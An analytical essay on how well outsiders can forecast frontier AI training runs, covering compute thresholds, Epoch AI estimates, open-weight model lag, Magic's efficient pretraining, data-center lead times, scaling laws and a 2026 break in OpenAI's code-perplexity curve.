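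Grok 4, released that July, was the third model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and a later Epoch AI table estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^26. Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025, so both forecasts may have been too high at this threshold, although models without a public estimate may make up the difference. Nobody outside the companies can complete the count for 2026, because the table has no compute estimates for leading closed models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI companies grew more skeptical about scaling up pretraining around the release of GPT-4.5, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports was widely seen as disappointing. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

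Even when a model has a compute estimate, it is hard to tell whether it passed a given threshold. Epoch AI labels an estimate "speculative" if it could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. GPT-5 has a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it may or may not have passed 10^26. For several other closed models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, so a count that uses these estimates partly measures ability instead of the size of the run. On models whose compute was already known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

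If the public estimates are right, xAI had the largest known training runs of 2025 but not the most capable model, so a forecaster who ranked companies by compute would have put the wrong one first. Among the 2025 models with public estimates, only xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 used more than about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half an order of magnitude below Grok 4's estimated compute. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in July, while GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with perhaps an eighth of the compute.

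### Who has the most capable models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work from Epoch AI's staff. In Epoch AI's table from May, the leaders were GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. The uncertainty ranges of all four overlapped, so their order was unclear.

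The closest followers include Chinese companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best of these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index. An earlier analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of about three months in October 2025.

The lag is longer for some skills. It was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless consider GLM-5.3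 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

A company can be only a few months behind the leaders and still have a much less capable model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long Z.ai would need to reach 60, especially if the leaders had just made a jump.

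These followers use surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 146 in December 2025, one point below Grok 4's score from July. Grok 4's estimated compute is about 120 times as large. Even if the Grok 4 estimate were 30 times too high, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have used only a quarter as much. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 are also below 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator who looked only at models above 10^25 FLOP would miss developers that were a few months behind the frontier.

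Forecasters predicting the next jump can usually ignore a company that is consistently four to seven months behind, because one of the leaders will probably make the jump first. The forecast could fail if a follower finds a much better method and overtakes the leaders without first building a huge cluster.

### Magic's cheap pretraining

A September 2026 result from Magic, a startup that builds coding models, makes this danger more concrete. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares Magic's models with open-weight base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute, for about $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times more compute, which did better than every publicly available base model Magic tested.

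In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) described DeepSeek's V4 family as "almost on the frontier" when it came out in April. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. Its test material included private code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. On the private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Magic's smaller model both scored 0.202, and Magic's larger model scored 0.194 (lower is better). Magic estimated the saving in compute by fitting a scaling law to its own runs and calculating how much compute it would need to match DeepSeek's loss.

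The saving was 48 times on code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on the mathematics solutions. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Magic's saving on the mathematics solutions was only 15 times. Magic also chose its training data to suit coding and AI research, and gave less priority to subjects such as sports and local news. "Fifty times" is therefore a reasonable summary for code and papers against one competitor, but another company with different aims would not get the same saving on every kind of text.

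The result shows that a company without a giant cluster can reach the pretraining quality of a strong open model from a few months earlier, but not that Magic has reached the frontier. Magic could not test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or GPT because their developers don't release them. If Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar improvements, they can apply them to far more chips and stay ahead. The public improvements Magic could find were much smaller than its own. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark were about 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2, while Magic was 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2 on code.

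A company that reaches a low pretraining loss also has much of the work still to do. DeepSeek improved its smaller V4 Flash model with further training in the summer of 2026, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 50, above the larger V4 Pro's 44. Magic would have to do well at these later stages too, and its report gives only losses for its models, not scores on tasks that users care about.

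The $0.5 million is the price of one run and excludes the research that made it possible. Magic's early attempts to scale up failed in many ways. Its gains came from tens of changes to the model's design, training method and data, and many ideas that improved tiny models did not improve large ones. Frontier developers also spend heavily on this kind of experimentation. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

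Magic's result weakens the premise mainly by making it cheaper to compete at the frontier. Its larger run used around 10^24 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 would be up to 100 times bigger and, at the same price per FLOP, would cost a few hundred million dollars. A well-funded startup that rents its chips could afford that. If the efficiency advantage held at that size, matching the run with DeepSeek's methods would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A forecaster tracking only the five developers with the most chips would have missed Magic.

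## Whether hardware shows when a run will finish

A forecaster with a complete list of developers still needs to know when each one will finish its next frontier run and how large that run will be. The second premise is that the developers' hardware shows both. Large data centers are hard to hide, and converting a chip count into FLOP takes only simple arithmetic, but the calculation requires several other numbers that usually only the company knows. The company can also change most of those numbers without building anything.

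### From chips to FLOP

The formula for a run is

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the run actually achieves. It is usually below half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a company runs 100,000 of them at 40 percent utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, the total is

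100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days and used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At top speed, those chips would have performed 10^26 FLOP in that time, so Meta achieved about 40 percent utilization.

The table changes one factor of the example at a time. The company can use any gain to make the run larger or finish it earlier.

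| Change to the example | FLOP after 100 days | Days to reach 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10^26 | 100 |
| 200,000 chips | 6.9 × 10^26 | 50 |
| 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast | 6.9 × 10^26 | 50 |
| 30 percent utilization | 2.6 × 10^26 | 133 |
| 20 percent utilization | 1.7 × 10^26 | 200 |

Small uncertainties about a training run combine into a large uncertainty about when it will finish. Suppose a forecaster knows that a run uses between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, at 20 to 40 percent utilization. After 100 days, the total could be between 0.9 × 10^26 and 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if the forecaster knew that the company was aiming for 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the run could take from 50 to 400 days.

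The reinforcement learning stage makes utilization harder to guess. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining but no more than about 20 percent for reinforcement learning. During that stage the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. If the company in the example used the last 50 of its 100 days for reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, its total would fall from 3.5 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with no change visible from outside the building.

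The formula also leaves out the run's start date. A run can't start at a new data center until the center is ready, but the company may start later or use the chips for something else first.

### How quickly runs grew, and how long they can get

Without these numbers for a particular run, a forecaster can use past trends. In data up to early 2025, the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year. Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 for models that were among the ten largest when released. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long.

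Because these factors multiply, Epoch AI compares them by their logarithms. The share of growth due to more chips, for example, is

ln 1.69 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) ≈ 40 percent

Longer runs account for about 33 percent and faster chips for about 27 percent. The three factors multiply to only 3.6, because Epoch AI does not have all three numbers for every model. Utilization may also have risen by about 10 percent a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

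Training runs probably can't keep getting longer. In a separate analysis of 38 models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that runs were getting 1.4 times as long each year, and estimated that it makes little economic sense to train for more than about nine months. A company that starts a long run commits early to methods and hardware that will soon be out of date, and might do better to wait and start a shorter run with improved ones.

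A simple model reproduces the nine-month figure. Fix the finishing date and let t be the length of the run in years. Doubling t doubles the number of operations, but the run has to start earlier, with worse methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, then

effective compute is proportional to t × e^(−gt)

The best length for a training run, in years, is t = 1 ÷ g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3 each year and that hardware performance for the same price grows 1.35 times a year. That gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, within Epoch AI's range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the trend Epoch AI measured, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September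 2029.

Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will slow unless companies add chips faster. Without the factor of 1.53 from longer runs, growth would fall from 4.2 to about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI suggests that companies could build clusters faster or spread a run over more of them.

Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit on run length. Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress at Anthropic is now 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it used to be. If the old rate was a factor of 3 a year, the same formula gives a best length of three to four months. A forecaster who extended the trend towards nine-month runs would then expect results months too late. The formula assumes that a company can't improve its methods during a run. If it can, a long run is less of a disadvantage.

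A training run may also have no single finishing date to predict. In reply to backslashN, Nesov inferred from the published loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining models they have already used. A company that works this way can release a version of a model, train it for another two months and release a better one.

### What the construction work reveals

Outsiders have good evidence about the size of AI data centers. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. In September 2024 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026, Meta's Prometheus had 760,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing capacity of the leading machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, so growth has sped up slightly.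 The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

In its June 2026 table, Epoch AI also projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and that no site would be larger until October 2027, when a Google data center called Goodnight would reach 2 million. Two more sites would follow soon after, with 3.5 million and 3.7 million. The forecast for Colossus 2 seems to have been about right, since Epoch AI called it the world's largest AI data center in November. A forecaster might conclude that the biggest runs on a single site will stay about the same size until late 2027, then more than triple within months.

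Such a forecast is possible because very large projects take a long time. Epoch AI estimated how long projects take from planning to use, for different amounts of investment in compute.

| Investment in compute | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
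| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expects this to slow growth, because investors prefer to scale up in stages and see what each stage earns before paying for the next. When Epoch AI made the estimate in 2025, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year and was on course to be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. Epoch AI says the effect might be only half as large. It had not yet slowed OpenAI's or Anthropic's spending by late 2026.

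Lead times apply to a company's total compute, but the size of one run also depends on its share of that total. Epoch AI noted that a company could keep increasing the size of its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two just by giving them a larger share.

Individual projects also depart from the usual lead times. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Epoch AI's lead-time analysis put the completion of Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but the June 2026 table has it reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about two years sooner.

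In September 2026, Epoch AI's explorer of data centers covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Even for these sites, it may be unclear who will train there. The table lists no user for the 3.5-million-chip campus in Cedar Rapids and three for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but the table now lists Anthropic as its user.

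### Many sites, many uses

The size of a company's largest site doesn't reliably indicate the size of its largest run, because the company can train one model across several sites. Epoch AI thinks Google probably did this with Gemini Ultra. Training across sites requires very fast connections between them because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, but Epoch AI judged the connections to be a smaller obstacle than finding enough electricity.

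Google is the clearest case of a company whose largest site may understate the size of the run it can attempt. It last held the single-site record in August 2024, and at the end of May 2026 its largest site in Epoch AI's table had about 310,000 H100-equivalents, well under half of Meta's Prometheus. But the table shows thirteen Google sites in operation by then, with about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total. If Google can connect enough of them, it can attempt a larger run than any company limited to one site, even the largest, and a forecaster watching for the next giant data center could miss that run.

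Most chips in any of these buildings are not used to train a flagship model. Companies use many of them to serve customers, and most of the compute reserved for research goes to other work. Epoch AI had already estimated this for OpenAI. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

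Denain and Wu took the FLOP used for each company's released models and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They then divided the total by what the company had spent on research compute. The spending period started a quarter earlier because companies pay for a model's training some months before releasing it. Final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from an uncertain estimate for its video models, and leaving those out of the final runs lowers it to about 12 percent. The remaining money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

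These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with failed jobs and pauses between runs. Three companies are also a small sample. But if a company normally gives a tenth of its research compute to final runs, it could in principle postpone experiments and make a final run several times larger without adding chips. It could also fill a huge new data center with experiments, and the flagship model outsiders expected would not appear.

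Forecasters would benefit if companies published how they divide their compute, as Anthropic has proposed. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check these figures. Until other companies do the same, forecasters have to guess how most companies on the list divide their compute.

### Anthropic's runs were smaller than outsiders thought

The best test so far of what outsiders can infer about training runs is Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Some took considerably less, according to Sam McCandlish, and some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier.

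The growth trend would have suggested far more compute. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the largest known run in July 2025. Growth of 4.2 times a year from there gives about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, at least 37 times as much as most of the year's Claude models used. The trend describes the largest runs, not typical ones, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But a forecaster who assumed that a frontier model needs as much compute as the trend predicts would have greatly overestimated the compute used for several of the year's Claude models.

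Anthropic had the chips for larger runs. Its main campus, which Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents from March 2026. At 40 percent utilization, the campus could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. A 100-day run of that size would need only about 29,000 H100-equivalents, around a twenty-fourth of the campus, and outsiders could not tell which chips it was using.

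Anthropic's spending is no better a guide to when a run will finish. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Given Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining utilization and rental prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $120 million to $560 million, or between 1 and 6 percent of that quarter's spending.

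Nesov's response shows how an experienced outsider can go wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using 8-bit numbers and the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he guessed 16-bit numbers and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. Each change halves the total, bringing it down to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An observer can't tell from a photograph of a data center which number format a training run used or how many chips. Nesov had relied partly on Anthropic's prices and apparent profits, and he now thinks the models are smaller and use the chips less efficiently when serving customers than he had assumed.

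IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that McCandlish also warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point in a California law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he admitted that it cannot see their figures. If he is right, OpenAI's and Google's runs may be closer to the outside estimates than Anthropic's were.

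When a run finishes can also depend on a company's decision rather than its hardware. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the security of the model's weights (its parameters) and "the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably it acts as intended. He considered six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

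Nesov thinks the delayed model is larger than Anthropic's current Fable models. He had expected an initial training run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, but now guesses 1.5 × 10^27 with 16-bit numbers. Within a week, an outsider following the company closely had reason to move the expected date by six weeks and cut the compute estimate by three-quarters, even though no data center had changed.

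Even with the new start and size, the finish date is hard to predict. If Anthropic began in mid-January 2027 and used the whole New Carlisle campus at its March 2026 size, a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 63 days and end around March 19. With a third of the campus, it would take 189 days and end in late July. In either case, Anthropic would then have to complete the reinforcement learning stage and decide when to release the model.

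### The largest run a company could finish

Hardware is much more informative about what a company cannot do. For any given date, the largest possible run is

largest run = all the company's chips × operations per second per chip × the best plausible utilization × the longest time available

Although OpenAI keeps most details of its training secret, hardware estimates give a fairly narrow range for how much compute it could put into a training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. A 100-day run using all of them at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers would have totaled between 4.3 × 10^27 and 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers could double both figures.

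OpenAI can choose to train a model with far less compute than its hardware allows. At the end of 2024, it had about 384,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days under the same assumptions. Training GPT-5, released the following August, took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a twentieth of that. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but the true figure would have to be about twenty times higher to reach the limit.

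The limit is more useful for ruling out companies and sites. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 77,000. A run of 10^27 FLOP there would take more than a year at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, which is longer than Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest sensible run. With 8-bit numbers it would take about six months, so a forecaster could rule out a run of 10^28 FLOP at that site with much more confidence than one of 10^27.

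Over longer periods, the limits become much less certain. In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a run could be by 2030, given limits on electricity, chip production and data, and the unavoidable delays in passing results between chips. Its central estimate was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, with electricity the most likely constraint. But the power that one company could gather across the United States would allow anything from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, a hundredfold range. Epoch AI did not try to settle whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run.

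According to the construction schedules, no site in Epoch AI's table could complete a run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, even with 8-bit numbers, because the largest sites open too late that year. A forecaster can rely on that unless the schedules are badly wrong or a company combines many sites. But the schedules don't show whether Anthropic's next model will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, or a tenth of that.

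## Whether compute predicts a model's loss

A forecaster who knew the exact FLOP count of a company's next training run would still have to turn it into a prediction about the model. The third premise is that training compute determines pretraining loss. This is very nearly true within a company that keeps its methods constant. But companies change their methods all the time, and in 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster than before, for reasons that are still in dispute.

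### The scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

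Compute enters the formula through N and D, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, which makes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Suppose DeepMind had used ten times the compute and split the increase evenly. Parameters and tokens would each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion, and the loss would be

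L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

A fall of 0.07 in loss means the model gives the correct token about 7 percent more probability on average. The next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.05. So each further drop of the same size requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov concludes from such diminishing returns that AI progress is closer to linear than exponential, because progress follows the logarithm of resources, which grow exponentially.

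The published constants were wrong, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's charts and found that the formula with the published constants fitted it badly. Their corrected values were roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
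|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the corrected constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. The recommended model size changes much more. For Chinchilla's compute, the best model has about 32 billion parameters under the published constants, less than half of Chinchilla's actual size, and about 73 billion under the corrected ones.

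A company may also have good reasons to depart from the best split. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on far more data than the formula recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models use up to a hundred times the recommended amount. If DeepMind had spent the tenfold increase in compute entirely on data and kept the model at 70 billion parameters, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.93. An even split would have reached the same loss with about six times the compute. An outsider who knew only the total FLOP could not tell which split the company had chosen.

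### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The most famous success of a scaling law is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described a simpler formula that uses compute directly:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the three constants to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase was very close to the forecast.

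The forecast worked because the small models and GPT-4 shared a recipe (the combination of model design, training method and data). The constants apply only to that recipe, and OpenAI could find them because it had trained the small models itself. Outsiders could not have repeated the forecast even if they had known exactly how many chips OpenAI had, because the company withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute. Its published chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1.

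Insiders still use loss this way. Kaplan calls it "an excellent research tool", for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a large run can fail in ways that small ones do not. According to Patel and Han, for example, the adjustments to the parameters can explode or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. A formula fitted to small runs can predict the large run's loss only if engineers solve these problems.

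### How better methods shift the curve

To account for algorithmic progress, forecasters usually replace training compute, C, in a scaling law with effective compute, C × G. G is how many times more compute an older recipe would need to reach the same loss. If G is 6, a run of 10^25 FLOP reaches the loss that the older recipe would have reached with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about six each year. At that rate, a run with Chinchilla's compute one year later would have a loss of about 1.88 instead of 1.94, using the published constants. That is most of the benefit of a tenfold larger run, without more chips. Epoch AI used a central estimate of threefold a year to calculate how long a training run can sensibly last, and that rate would give a loss of 1.90. After three years, the two rates produce 216-fold and 27-fold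 gains, so a forecaster who chose the wrong one would misjudge effective compute by a factor of eight. The higher estimate comes from benchmark scores, which also rise when the later stages of training improve, so it probably overstates how quickly pretraining improves.

Patel and Han tried to measure where the gains in pretraining come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public training dataset. They trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data varied, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

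At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as 12.0 times more compute, and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. The 2019 data contained only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data came from much larger web crawls, and its creators had trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

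Multiplying the two gains gives a total gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate. Patel and Han used only public methods, left out the later stages of training, and relied on very small runs. A run of 10^19 FLOP is about two million times smaller than GPT-4's. They suspect selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think better model recipes helped mainly by making huge runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small runs can't measure.

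Some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model is active for each token. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. In that case G depends on C, and a company could reject a method after small experiments even though it would have saved much more compute in the main run.

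This also makes reported rates of progress hard to interpret. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about threefold. But if it had used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might have needed just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies use the first calculation and that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from it. Such figures overstate what better methods would achieve if training runs stopped growing.

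Nesov doubts that yearly gains multiply, because he thinks most improvements help the models of their time and stop mattering a few years later. A commenter on the same page replies that many of the important ones, such as the transformer design and reinforcement learning for reasoning, still work at larger scales. If Nesov is right, a sixfold yearly gain could be accurate for a one-year forecast but far too high for a five-year forecast.

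### The break in OpenAI's curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of files from its own codebase. The values were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The calculation uses natural logarithms (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026), so these models assigned the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

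Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

The size of the speed-up in early 2026 is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR now says that loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since then, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier rate of 0.022 a year also averages over very uneven progress. At that rate, loss falls by less than 0.1 between 2022 and February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, which leaves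 very little for the years between GPT-4 and the speed-up.

The pace in 2026 looks less extreme when compared with the average since GPT-4's release. Loss fell from 0.91 at that release to 0.76 or lower in November 2026, an average of at least 0.04 a year, and the rate after the break is about four times that. Fitting two lines that meet also can't show whether the pace changed lastingly or loss fell in one or two large steps. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break had the same limitation.

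OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, but Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP, which would test the third premise directly. Without those figures, outsiders have to judge the possible causes of the break from indirect evidence.

### Possible faults in the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little unseen code to test on.

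A small test set makes the figures less representative of code in general. But OpenAI tested every model on the same files, so an unlucky choice of files would not by itself make the curve steeper in 2026. A change in the training data could make it steeper, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one thing pretraining researchers adjust. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss on its codebase would have fallen faster than loss on other kinds of text.

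The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is another possible source of error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about twice as many distinct tokens. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, so the same text contains fewer of them, and the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. For this reason, the notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* advise against comparing perplexity across vocabularies.

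If o200k divided OpenAI's code into just 5 percent fewer tokens than cl100k, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.91 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would cancel out more than two years of progress at the rate METR found before the break.

According to thezvi, OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. The chart may well therefore understate how much its pretraining improved between 2023 and 2025, and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. In the 5 percent example, correcting the figures would reduce the ratio from seven to around four. But the steep fall in 2026 would remain unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again that year, this time to one with shorter tokens, so a measurement fault is unlikely to have created the break.

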